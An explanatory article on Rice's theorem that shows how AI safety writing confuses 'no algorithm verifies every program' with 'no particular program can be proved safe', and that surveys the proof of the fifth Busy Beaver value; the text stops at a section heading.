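# Quantifier-order misreadings of Rice's theorem in AI safety writing

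## What does Rice's theorem say?

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, which studies the problems a computer could solve with unlimited time and memory. According to the theorem, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Programmers mostly know it as the reason no tool can find every bug in every piece of software without false alarms. Writers on the risks of AI also cite it, often to claim that nobody could ever prove a particular AI system safe, which the theorem does not support. Seeing the difference between the two claims requires the theorem's exact statement, which uses a few technical terms.

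### Programs and what they compute

A program is a finite text of instructions, and its input is the data it starts from. Take a program that receives a whole number, repeatedly subtracts 2 until it reaches exactly 0, and then returns the number of subtractions. Given 6, it returns 3 and stops, so it *halts* on 6. Given 7, it goes from 1 to −1 and keeps subtracting forever, so it does not halt on 7.

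This program computes a function, a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. The function gives half the input when the input is even and has no output when the input is odd. Functions that programs compute can have gaps like this, so mathematicians call them *partial computable functions*. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, a program that checks whether its input is even, divides it by 2 if so and otherwise loops forever has the same outputs and gaps as the subtracting program. Every partial computable function has infinitely many programs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains, one can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it.

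A *semantic property* of a program depends only on the function the program computes, not on how the code is written. "Returns 3 when given 6" is semantic, and both halving programs have it. "Is under ten lines long" is not semantic, because padding the code can change its length without changing the function. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. "Returns 3 when given 6" is non-trivial, but "either halts on 6 or does not" is trivial because every program has it.

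An *algorithm* here means a procedure that always finishes with an answer, such as long division. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every case correctly, as with "is this whole number even?", and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. Keller (2006), in *Notes on Effective Computability*, warns students that these words apply to families of tasks to be handled uniformly by one algorithm, not to a single task with a yes-or-no answer. It therefore makes no sense to call "is 7 even?" undecidable, however hard someone finds it.

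### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*: given the text of a program and an input, does the program halt on that input? The answer is obvious for some programs, such as the subtracting program, but very hard to find for others. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a loop of a few lines that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that the loop stops from every starting number. By 2020 people had checked every starting number up to 2<sup>68</sup> and found no exception, but no one had found a general proof.

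One can always run the program and wait to see whether it halts. If it does, the observer will eventually find out, but if it doesn't, the observer can never learn this by waiting alone.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose an algorithm $H$ could do this, always returning "halts" or "runs for ever". Then one could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ halts when given its own text as input. $D$ loops for ever if $H$ returns "halts" and stops if $H$ returns "runs for ever". When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what $H$ returns, so $H$ is wrong about $D$. This contradicts the assumption that $H$ is always correct, so no such algorithm exists.

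Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the proof there. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, and he proved that it is undecidable whether a machine keeps producing digits without end. Stephen Kleene published the familiar halting argument in 1952, and the name "halting problem" appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit, since he supplied nearly all the ideas.

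### The theorem in words and in symbols

A *general verifier* for a property is an algorithm that takes any program as input, always halts, and correctly answers whether the program has that property. By Rice's theorem, if a property is semantic and non-trivial, it has no general verifier.

For the version in symbols, note that every program is a text, so one can put all programs in a list and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write $\varphi_e$ for the partial function that program number $e$ computes, and let $I$ be the set of numbers of the programs that have the property. The property is semantic when

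$$e \in I \ \text{ and } \ \varphi_e = \varphi_d \quad \text{together imply} \quad d \in I,$$

where the equals sign means the same outputs and the same gaps. It is non-trivial when $I$ is neither empty nor the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all whole numbers from 0 up. If both conditions hold, there is no computable function $V$, defined for every $e$, with $V(e) = 1$ when $e \in I$ and $V(e) = 0$ when $e \notin I$.

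Rice worked with the set of numbers that a program lists as its outputs, whereas modern textbooks use functions. He also put the result in plain words, writing that there is "no effective general method" for deciding whether the set has the property. He immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### A proof with a forbidden act

Suppose a program controls a valve at a chemical plant and must never open it. We can treat opening the valve as an output, so that a program opens it by returning the word OPEN. The property "never returns OPEN, whatever the input" is semantic because it depends only on outputs. It is also non-trivial, because a program that always returns 0 has it and a program that always returns OPEN lacks it.

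The proof shows that a general verifier for this property would solve the halting problem.

1. Assume that $V$ is such a verifier. It takes any program and halts with "yes" if the program never returns OPEN, and with "no" otherwise.
2. Pick any program $q$ and any input $x$ for which one would like to know whether $q$ halts.
3. Write a new program $T$ with these instructions: ignore the input; run $q$ on $x$ and throw away whatever it returns; then return OPEN. In short, run $q$, then do the forbidden act.
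4. If $q$ halts on $x$, then $T$ gets past its second instruction and returns OPEN, so $V$ must return "no" for $T$. If $q$ runs for ever on $x$, then $T$ never reaches the last instruction and returns nothing at all, so $V$ must return "yes".
5. Give the text of $T$ to $V$. The answer "no" means that $q$ halts on $x$, and "yes" means that it does not.

Since $q$ and $x$ could be anything, this procedure solves the halting problem. No algorithm does that, so $V$ does not exist.

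The procedure never runs $T$. It only writes $T$ down, which always finishes, and $V$ halts by assumption, so the whole procedure halts too. $T$ must discard the output of $q$, because otherwise $q$ could open the valve itself, and the verdict on $T$ would no longer show whether $q$ halts. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction with an explicit routine that harms humans in place of the valve, and avoids this problem by having the first program run in isolation from the outside world.

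### The same proof for any property

The same argument works beyond the valve example. Let $P$ be any non-trivial semantic property, and suppose $V$ is a general verifier for it. The proof needs a reference program for comparison, usually the program $N$ that loops forever on every input, so that the function it computes is undefined everywhere. The construction differs slightly depending on whether $N$ has $P$.

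If $N$ lacks $P$, some other program $a$ has $P$, because $P$ is non-trivial. Given $q$ and $x$, let $T$ be the program that, on input $y$, runs $q$ on $x$, then runs $a$ on $y$ and returns the result. If $q$ halts on $x$, $T$ computes the same function as $a$. If $q$ does not halt on $x$, $T$ computes the same function as $N$. Because $P$ is semantic, $T$ has $P$ in the first case and lacks it in the second, so $V$ returns "yes" for $T$ exactly when $q$ halts on $x$.

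If $N$ has $P$, we instead choose a program $b$ that lacks $P$ and use it in place of $a$. Now $V$ returns "no" precisely when $q$ halts. The valve example falls under this case. A program that loops forever never opens the valve, so $N$ has the safety property, and $b$ is the program that returns OPEN.

Keller stresses that the proof needs the split. If $N$ and the program spliced in after $q$ both had $P$, then $T$ would have $P$ whether or not $q$ halted, so we could not use $V$'s verdict to tell whether $q$ halts. In the formal proof, the s-m-n theorem guarantees that an algorithm can produce the text of $T$ from the text of $q$.

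### Programs that always halt

The valve question remains undecidable even if every submitted program always halts. A modified $T$ takes a number $n$ as input, runs $q$ on $x$ for at most $n$ steps, and returns OPEN if $q$ has finished by then and 0 otherwise. This version halts on every input, and it returns OPEN for some $n$ exactly when $q$ halts on $x$. A verifier that needed to be right only about always-halting programs would therefore still solve the halting problem. Møller and Schwartzbach prove a result of this kind for program failure in general: no algorithm decides whether a program can ever reach its "fail" state, even if every program it has to judge halts on all inputs.

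Rice showed in 1953 that his theorem about the sets that programs list still holds when the programs always halt. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages*, a set of lecture slides, recommends languages without unrestricted recursion as a way around the theorem. This is good advice, but it only partly solves the problem. Such languages have no halting problem, and questions about one input are easy to answer by running the program on that input, but a question about all of infinitely many inputs can remain undecidable.

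### What the theorem leaves alone

Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself. Keller's example is "has fewer than 100 states", which you can check by counting. Another example is "halts within five steps", which you can check by running the machine for five steps. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and leave out the word "semantic". Taken literally, their version would make counting states impossible. The omission matters because properties of code can guarantee properties of behaviour. If a programming language has only one instruction that opens the valve, a program without that instruction never opens it, and a text search is enough to check. Type checking also uses the text of a program to rule out some behaviour. The checker applies rules chosen so that any program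 that passes cannot make certain errors when it runs, but it also rejects some programs that would never have made them.

The theorem also does not apply to a finite collection of programs. For any thousand programs, some table of "yes" or "no" answers is correct for all of them, and a program that looks up answers in that table decides the question for the whole collection. Finding the correct table may take a great deal of work, but a finite list of cases cannot make a question undecidable.

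Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives a definite and correct answer, but it permits a checker that may answer "don't know" as long as every definite answer it gives is correct. A checker that always answered "don't know" would meet that standard and be useless, so the engineering challenge, as Møller and Schwartzbach put it, is to answer "yes" as often as possible within a reasonable computing time.

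More commonly, engineers build checkers that err on one side only. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and *complete* if it approves every program that has it. Rice's theorem forbids an always-halting checker that is both, for all programs at once. It allows a sound one that sometimes refuses a good program. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, shows how such a checker can establish a fact about infinitely many inputs in a few steps. Consider the function

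$$g(x, y) = (16y + 3)(2x + 1)$$

on whole numbers, and suppose the forbidden act is to return an even number. The checker forgets the numbers and keeps only whether each one is even, odd or unknown. The inputs are unknown. But 16 times anything is even, and adding 3 makes it odd; 2 times anything is even, and adding 1 makes it odd; and odd times odd is odd. So $g$ never returns an even number, whatever its inputs, and the checker did not have to try any of them.

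The same notes give the function $h(x) = x + (-x)$, which always returns 0, as a case where this kind of reasoning is inconclusive. A checker that tracks only signs cannot determine the sign of a positive number plus a negative one, so it cannot rule out that $h$ returns a positive number. A checker with a rule for adding a number to its own negative would handle $h$ correctly but would fail on some other program.

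### "For every" and "there exists"

Logicians call the phrases "for every" and "there exists" *quantifiers*, because they indicate how many things a statement is about, and write them $\forall$ and $\exists$. When a sentence contains one of each, their order changes the meaning. In a building where each door has its own lock, for every door there exists a key that opens it, but there does not exist a key that opens every door. The first claim allows a different key for each door, while the second requires one key for all of them. The University of Washington's *The Order of Mixed Quantifiers* gives the example that "everyone likes someone" does not mean "there is someone whom everyone likes."

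Rice's theorem has the form of the statement about the missing master key. With $V$ standing for algorithms and $p$ for programs, it reads

$$\neg\,\exists V\ \forall p\ \ (V \text{ halts on } p \text{ with the right answer}),$$

that is, there does not exist an algorithm that is right about every program. An equivalent wording is that for every algorithm there exists a program on which it fails. The program may be a different one for each algorithm, as in the halting proof, where $D$ had $H$ built into it and was a counterexample to $H$ in particular. That no key opens every door is compatible with every door having a key, and the misreading of Rice's theorem in writing on AI safety begins when someone infers from the missing master key that some particular door will never open.

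## What goes wrong when the quantifiers change places?

The mistake is easiest to see with one property in view. Take the valve property, "never returns OPEN, whatever the input", and call a program safe if it has that property. Call an algorithm a *candidate* if it reads the text of a program and tries to answer "yes" for safe programs and "no" for the rest. A candidate fails on a program if it gives the wrong answer or never answers at all. Here are three statements that sound alike:

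1. For every candidate, there is a program on which it fails.
2. There is a program on which every candidate fails.
3. No program has a proof that it is safe.

Statement 3 brings in something new, because a proof is always a proof in some *formal system*, or *theory*: a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check and list. Two standard theories are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC set theory, which is enough for most of mathematics. Write $R(V,p)$ for "candidate $V$ halts on program $p$ with the right answer", and $F \vdash \mathrm{Safe}(p)$ for "theory $F$ proves that $p$ is safe". The statements become

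$$\begin{aligned}
(1)\quad & \forall V\ \exists p\ \ \neg R(V,p)\\
(2)\quad & \exists p\ \forall V\ \ \neg R(V,p)\\
(3)\quad & \forall p\ \ F \nvdash \mathrm{Safe}(p)
\end{aligned}$$

Statement 1 is Rice's theorem for the valve property, and it is true. Statements 2 and 3 are false. A table with four candidates and four programs shows how statement 1 can hold while statement 2 fails.

| Candidate | `return 0` | `return OPEN` | `if 1 = 2, return OPEN; otherwise return 0` | `if the input is 7, return OPEN; otherwise return 0` |
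|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yes" | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Always answer "no" | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Answer "no" if the text contains OPEN, otherwise "yes" | right | right | wrong | right |
| Run the program on input 0; answer "no" if it returns OPEN, otherwise "yes" | right | right | right | wrong |

Every row of the table contains a "wrong", and by Statement 1 this holds for any candidate, however clever, once the columns include every program. Statement 2 requires a column containing only "wrong", but the first two rows ensure that every column contains a "right". Those two candidates ignore the program, and since any program is either safe or not, one of them is right about it.

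Each candidate fails on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a list of those programs with the correct answers would turn it into a general verifier. Even so, no single program makes all the candidates fail.

### The step that fails

People who argue from Rice's theorem to "nobody can ever prove this AI safe" usually treat three inferences as one. They first swap the quantifiers, which turns statement 1 into statement 2. Then they go from some program to every program, or to the program they are discussing. Finally, they go from "every algorithm fails on it" to "it has no proof".

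A "for every... there exists" statement does not imply the matching "there exists... for every" statement. In the halting proof, for example, $D$ defeats $H$ but need not defeat any other algorithm. The implication does hold in the other direction, since if one key opens every door, then every door has a key that opens it.

The move from some program to every program is invalid too. Even if statement 2 were true, we could conclude nothing from it about a particular AI system until someone showed that this system was the bad program.

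The last step is valid if the theory is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. Suppose a sound theory $F$ proves that $p$ is safe. Then an algorithm can list the proofs of $F$ and answer "yes" when it finds a proof that the submitted program is safe. That algorithm is right about $p$. So if every algorithm failed on $p$, $F$ could not prove that $p$ is safe. The argument still fails, because there is no program on which every algorithm fails.

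This link between algorithms and proofs holds in only one direction. The candidate that always answers "yes" is right about every safe program, including any that cannot be proved safe. Refuting statement 2 therefore does not refute statement 3, which needs its own counterexample.

The one-line program `return 0` provably never returns OPEN, because it ignores its input and always returns 0. This proof is complete and covers infinitely many inputs, and Peano arithmetic can express it once programs are encoded as numbers. In reply to *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, a forum post about AI agents that read each other's code, a commenter used the same program as an example for halting. It provably halts, although no algorithm solves the halting problem.

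Another commenter in that discussion pointed to programming languages such as Coq, where any program that passes the type checker is guaranteed to halt. The checker in effect proves halting for each of the infinitely many programs it accepts, even though no general verifier for halting exists.

### Life on Mars

Refuting statement 2 with two algorithms that ignore their input can feel like cheating. A standard puzzle in computer science courses, from Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation, deals with this. In a University of Illinois problem set's version, a language (in this field, a set of strings) contains exactly one string, which is 0 if nobody will ever find life on Mars and 1 if somebody someday will. Students have to say whether the language is decidable.

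The answer is yes, though people may be tempted to say no because nobody knows what the string is. One algorithm accepts the string 0 and rejects everything else, and another does the same for the string 1. One of the two decides the language, and a language is decidable as long as a correct algorithm exists, even if nobody can tell which one it is. A version of the exercise from IIIT Delhi, a technical university in India, includes a reminder that the string has a fixed value, which may be unknown to us.

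The same reasoning works for any single yes-or-no question. In *Undecidable problems*, a survey covering many branches of mathematics, Poonen (2012) concludes that no single question is undecidable in this sense, because some algorithm outputs the right answer even if nobody knows which one. "Is this AI system safe?" is a single question once the system and the exact meaning of "safe" are fixed, so either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly.

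A question with finitely many cases is always decidable, however many there are, because a program can look up the answers in a table. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper with an appendix on undecidability, counts $2^n$ possible tables for $n$ yes-or-no cases, one of which is right. An infinite family can be decidable for a similar reason. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022), a paper on the theory of machine learning, gives the case where every member of a family has the same answer, so either "always yes" or "always no" decides the whole family. For example, a single program has infinitely many padded copies, but they all compute the same function and so agree on every semantic property. A question can only be undecidable if it has infinitely many cases and the answer varies among them.

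One might object that "always answer yes" is not verification, because people who ask whether anyone can establish that an AI system is safe want an answer backed by reasons, not a lucky guess. This is a good objection, but it is an argument against using the word "undecidable" for a single system. Decidability doesn't require reasons, and any single yes-or-no question is trivially decidable, so calling one system's safety "undecidable" is false, and calling it "decidable" is true but uninformative. Since people want a proof, it is more useful to ask in which theory the system's safety is provable.

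### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Part of the confusion comes from a second meaning of "undecidable", which does apply to single statements. Logicians call a statement undecidable in a theory, or less ambiguously *independent* of it, if the theory proves neither the statement nor its negation. Poonen's example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between the sizes of the set of whole numbers and the set of real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, assuming that ZFC is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel found the first independent statements in 1931, a few years before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined algorithms precisely and proved that no algorithm answers every question in certain families. Poonen notes that "undecidable" now usually refers to families of questions, since "independent" covers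 the other meaning.

*Projected Entangled Pair States* calls the two meanings of "undecidable" "algorithmically undecidable" and "axiomatically undecidable". *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) first distinguishes a generic type from a specific one, but then uses "undecidable" for both because they usually arise together. That is reasonable in a paper about infinite families of physical systems. Using one word for both causes trouble when a reader learns that "AI safety is undecidable", which is true of the family of all programs, and applies it to a single system. A single system's safety can be undecidable only in the sense of being independent of a theory's axioms, and Rice's theorem does not show this for any particular system.

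The two meanings are connected. Poonen shows that if no algorithm decides a family of questions, and a theory can express each question and never proves a wrong answer to one, then infinitely many of the questions are independent of the theory. If only finitely many were independent, a program could decide the family by looking up the answers to those in a table and, for any other question, listing the theory's theorems until the answer appeared.

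The order of the quantifiers matters in this result too. Every suitable theory leaves some questions open, but as Poonen points out, which questions those are depends on the theory. It does not follow that some question stays open in every theory. Suppose that a program is safe but a sound theory $F$ has no proof of it. Adding the axiom "this program is safe" to $F$ gives a theory that is still sound and proves the program safe in one line. This is the "always answer yes" trick again, and it is no more useful here, because only people who already believe the program is safe have a reason to accept the new axiom. A claim about provability should therefore name a theory that people accept on other grounds, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC.

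A recent result in physics shows how much the two meanings can differ. In *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, Shiraishi (2026) studied square grids of quantum particles in which each particle interacts with its neighbours. A grid is *frustration-free* if a single state of the whole grid gives every interaction its lowest possible energy. Finite calculations settle this for a grid of any one size, but it is hard to determine whether a given set of interactions is frustration-free at every size.

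Shiraishi proved two things about this question:

- Fix $d$, which measures how many distinct states a single particle can have. There is then a cutoff size $L(d)$ such that any interactions that are frustration-free on a grid of that size are frustration-free on all grids. The question is therefore decidable for each $d$, even though there are infinitely many possible sets of interactions: an algorithm only has to check one grid.
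- If ZFC is consistent, there is a particular set of interactions that is frustration-free at every size, although ZFC cannot prove it.

These results are compatible because the first shows only that a cutoff exists. Checking the grid at the cutoff size would give a proof if ZFC could also prove that this size is a cutoff. No algorithm computes a valid cutoff for every $d$. For the value of $d$ in the unprovable example, ZFC proves that a cutoff exists but cannot prove that any particular number is a cutoff. As with the string about Mars, a correct algorithm exists, but here ZFC cannot prove which one is correct.

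So a question can be decidable for a whole family even though one member's answer has no proof in ZFC. Halting is undecidable for programs in general, but there is a very short proof that `return 0` halts. Knowing whether a question is decidable for a family therefore does not tell us whether the answer for a particular member has a proof.

### Two programs that add

Ordinary code shows the difference between a family and its members more simply. The simplest program for adding whole numbers $a$ and $b$ is `return a+b`. In an online argument about AI safety, a commenter wrote a second, stranger one, which has some Turing machine $M$ built into it and works as follows:

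1. Run $M$ for $a$ steps.
2. If $M$ has halted by then, return $a + b - 1$.
3. Otherwise, return $a + b$.

The second program always halts, and it adds correctly for all inputs exactly when $M$ runs forever. If $M$ halts at step $k$, the program gives the right sum when $a < k$ and a wrong one when $a \geq k$. If $k$ is a trillion, nobody testing the program on everyday sums would notice the error.

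How hard it is to judge the second program depends on $M$. If $M$ only jumps back and forth between two instructions, it never halts, and a proof that the program adds takes a couple of sentences. If $M$ halts at step 5, one test shows that the program doesn't add, because it gives 5 for $5 + 1$. If nobody knows whether $M$ halts, nobody knows whether the program adds. An algorithm that gave the right verdict for every $M$ would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

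"Adds two numbers" is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies to it just as it does to safety, yet we can still be sure that `return a+b` adds two numbers. If the theorem ruled out proofs about particular programs, nobody could know that a pocket calculator adds. The commenter argued that someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds, and can choose one that is easy to understand, without having to sort all possible programs into those that add and those that don't.

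When $M$ never halts, the two programs compute the same function, so they have the same semantic properties. But one has an obvious proof of correctness and the other may have none that anybody can find, because the difficulty of proving a semantic property depends on how the code is written.

For some properties, a designer can use this. Suppose that a program $p$ never returns OPEN, but nobody can prove it. The designer can write a new program that runs $p$ on its input and returns the result, or 0 if the result is OPEN. Since $p$ never returns OPEN, the new program computes the same function as $p$. Its safety is easy to prove without understanding $p$. The method relies on recognising the forbidden output, which is simple for the word OPEN and much harder for something like subtly bad medical advice.

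A modern AI system may well be closer to the second of the two adders, since a large neural network is produced by training and nobody writes it with a proof in mind. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how particular systems are built and what current methods can do with them. Rice's theorem does not provide such evidence.

### How English hides the change

Statements 1 and 2 are easy to tell apart in symbols, which show the order of $\forall$ and $\exists$. English sentences often leave this order ambiguous, especially when they contain "cannot".

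The word "any" is ambiguous in negative sentences. "She can't answer any question" normally means that she can answer none, while "she can't answer just any question" means that there are some she can't answer. "We cannot verify any program" is naturally read in the first sense, which makes it false. Rice's theorem supports the claim that "we have no method that can verify any program you like", where "any" means "every".

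Teaching material has the same problem. A University of Illinois course text states Rice's theorem as "we can't make programs that answer any non-trivial question about other programs". Read literally, this rules out a program that answers even one such question about one other program. The next paragraph corrects this with the "huge caveat" that undecidability results show only that we can't solve every instance of a problem. It adds that real tools can tell whether most of the programs they receive will halt, but that there is always some program for which they have to answer "I can't tell". A student who remembers only the first statement will misread the theorem.

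"Arbitrary" has a different meaning in mathematics than in ordinary English. When mathematicians write "let $p$ be an arbitrary program", they are about to prove something that holds for every program. In this sense, "no algorithm can verify an arbitrary program" is correct, because no single algorithm works for every program. Outside mathematics, an arbitrary AI is just some AI or other, so readers can easily conclude that nobody can verify the particular AI in front of them. The forum post about agents reading each other's code makes this mistake. It correctly states that no agent can reliably analyse an "arbitrary B", but then concludes that an agent cannot work out its own decision theory from its own source code, which is one particular program.

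The word "an" can have the same effect. "No algorithm can determine whether an AI is safe" has at least two readings. It can mean that no single algorithm works for every AI, which is true if "AI" covers all programs. It can also mean that there is some AI on which every algorithm fails, which is statement 2. "An AI cannot have a proof of safety" sounds like a general truth about AI systems, just as "a whale is a mammal" is about whales, and this makes it statement 3.

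The phrase "in general" also causes misreadings. To a mathematician, "we cannot verify safety in general" means that no method works in all cases, which would be true even if each method failed on only one case. Many other readers will take it to mean that verification usually fails. Rice's theorem does not establish how often verification fails on the programs people actually write.

### A test for any sentence

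Four questions will sort out most sentences about what nobody can verify, decide or prove.

1. What ranges over what? Rewrite the sentence with "for every" and "there is" in a definite order. If it comes out as "for every algorithm there is a program", Rice's theorem may support it. If it begins "there is a program" or "for this program", the theorem does not.
2. Which theory? If the sentence is about proof, it should be possible to name the axioms. "ZFC does not prove that this program is safe" is a definite claim that would need an argument about this program. "Nobody can prove it" leaves out the theory.
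3. Which class of programs? Rice's theorem is about all programs, and for properties like the valve property the limit remains even if all the programs halt. It disappears for any finite collection, such as all the programs that fit on a particular disk, although the correct table of answers may be impossible to find in practice.
4. What would a "don't know" cost? The theorem allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes declines to answer, so the sentence matters in practice only if declining is expensive.

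The true version of "it is mathematically impossible to verify that an AI will not harm people" is that for every algorithm there is some program whose harmfulness it gets wrong or never settles, assuming harm has been defined as a semantic property. That program can be any program, including one that nobody would ever build. If "verify" means "prove", the speaker also has to name a formal theory; otherwise the claim is only about algorithms.

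The answer to the last question depends on who is asking. A company deciding whether to release one system can treat "don't know" as "no" and redesign the system until the checker approves it, though this takes time and may reduce performance. A regulator that had to give a final yes or no on every program anyone might submit, without ever rejecting a safe one or approving a dangerous one, could not treat "don't know" as "no" and would need a general verifier.

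## Have hard individual programs been settled by proof?

Programs like `return 0` and `return a+b` are easy to prove things about, so proofs about them are weak evidence that we can prove things about complicated programs. The Busy Beaver problem is a harder test because it involves programs that nobody designed to be understood and a property, halting, that is undecidable in general. It requires determining whether each of a very large number of small programs halts. In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished this for every program of a certain size.

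### The Busy Beaver problem

The programs are Turing machines. Each has an endless tape of cells holding 0 or 1, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol the head might read, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts if it reaches a blank entry in the table. In this five-state example, "1RB" means "write 1, move right, go to state B".

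| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | (blank: halt) | 0LA |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes a 1, moves right and enters state B, where it reads another 0, writes another 1 and moves right again. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, when it reads a 0 in state E.

In 1962 Tibor Radó asked which machine with $n$ states runs longest before halting, counting only machines that do halt when started on a tape of zeros. $S(n)$ is the number of steps that machine takes. It exists for every $n$, because there are only finitely many machines with $n$ states. But no algorithm computes $S(n)$ for all $n$. If one did, we could find out whether a given $n$-state machine halts by running it for $S(n)$ steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. This would solve the halting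 problem for machines that start on a tape of zeros, which is also undecidable.

The first three values are 1, 6 and 21. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case looked "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that $S(4) = 107$. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine above in 1989. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is.

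### Listing the machines

Each of the ten entries in a five-state table can be blank or hold one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions, five states). That gives $21^{10}$ tables, about 16.7 trillion. The proof has to show that each of these machines either halts within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever.

The method shortens the list of machines by filling in their tables only as needed. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a blank entry, then makes a new machine for each way of filling that entry and repeats the process with each one. If a machine runs forever without reaching its remaining blank entries, their contents make no difference, so a single proof covers every way of filling them. The method also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states, and some mirror images. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could have known this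 number in advance, because the branching depends on which machines halt.

### Programs that may answer "unknown"

Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, the online collaboration behind the proof, in 2022. Its contributors wrote *deciders*, programs that take a machine as input and always finish with the answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. (Computer scientists normally reserve the word "decider" for an algorithm that never declines to answer.) In *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Stérin calls a decider correct if its HALT and NONHALT answers are always true. Rice's theorem permits such deciders. Every correct decider must answer UNKNOWN on at least one machine, but a different correct decider can settle that machine.

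A simple decider runs a machine for a limited number of steps and records each *configuration*, meaning the state, head position and tape contents. If a configuration repeats, the machine will loop forever, so the answer is NONHALT. If the machine reaches a blank entry, the answer is HALT. If neither happens within the limit, the answer is UNKNOWN. A more general version also catches machines that repeat a pattern while moving along the tape.

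Most of the other deciders look for a set of configurations that meets three conditions:

- The starting configuration is in the set.
- One step from any configuration in the set leads to another configuration in the set.
- No configuration in the set is a halting one.

A machine with such a set can never leave it, so it never halts. The set can include many configurations that the machine never visits, which helps when the larger set is easier to describe. For example, suppose a machine's only instruction is that when it reads 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and stays in state A. The set of configurations in state A with zeros everywhere on the tape meets all three conditions. This proves, without following the run, that the machine never halts.

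The proof passes each machine through a series of methods until one of them settles it. Blanchard and colleagues give these counts, for a slightly simplified version of the series:

| Method | Run forever | Halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting loops, including moving ones | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets described by short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Closed sets described by repeated words | 6,577 | 0 |
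| Certificates using finite automata | 23 | 0 |
| Certificates using weighted automata | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| **Total** | **133,005,895** | **48,379,894** |

Loop detection settled nearly 97% of the machines, and the second method settled all but 6,837 of the remaining six million. The automata in the fourth and fifth rows are simple machines that describe a suitable set of configurations. Finding one could take weeks of computer search, but checking it is quick, so the contributors found all 40 automata beforehand and the proof only checks them.

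### The thirteen individual proofs

The deciders could not settle 13 machines, so contributors analyzed these individually, working out what each one was doing and then proving that it runs forever.

The machine Skelet #1 enters a loop, but only after more than $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps, and each pass through the loop takes 8,468,569,863 steps. No computer could simulate this one step at a time. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop with a simulator that skips long stretches of predictable behaviour, and Maja Kądziołka then formally verified the result.

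Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, which write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers. It halts if the counters ever get out of step, and the proof shows that they never do. Five other machines keep two binary counters and go through a complicated reset when one counter overflows. They would halt if that counter overflowed again during the reset. Another five keep three numbers in a fixed relation and would halt if the relation failed.

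Skelet #17 was the last program to be settled. It repeatedly transforms a list of whole numbers, and it halts only if the first two numbers are 0 and all the others are even. The formal proof that this never happens takes almost 7,000 lines.

### Checking the proof

Brady finished his 1983 proof for four states by reading printouts of the remaining machines until he was satisfied that none would stop. For five states, a contributor known as mxdys put the whole proof into Coq (now called Rocq), a *proof assistant*, or program that checks every step of a formal proof. The listing of machines and the deciders are programs inside Coq. The proof establishes that they are correct, and Coq then runs them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

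Readers have to trust Coq and read a 121-line file with the definitions and the final statement, but they don't have to check all 27,274 lines of the main proof. The result is proved in Coq's logic plus one axiom, which says that two functions are equal if they give equal outputs for every input. The proof now also has a version in Lean, another proof assistant. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of it, and the last part was finished on July 25, 2026.

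### The forty machines in the containment paper

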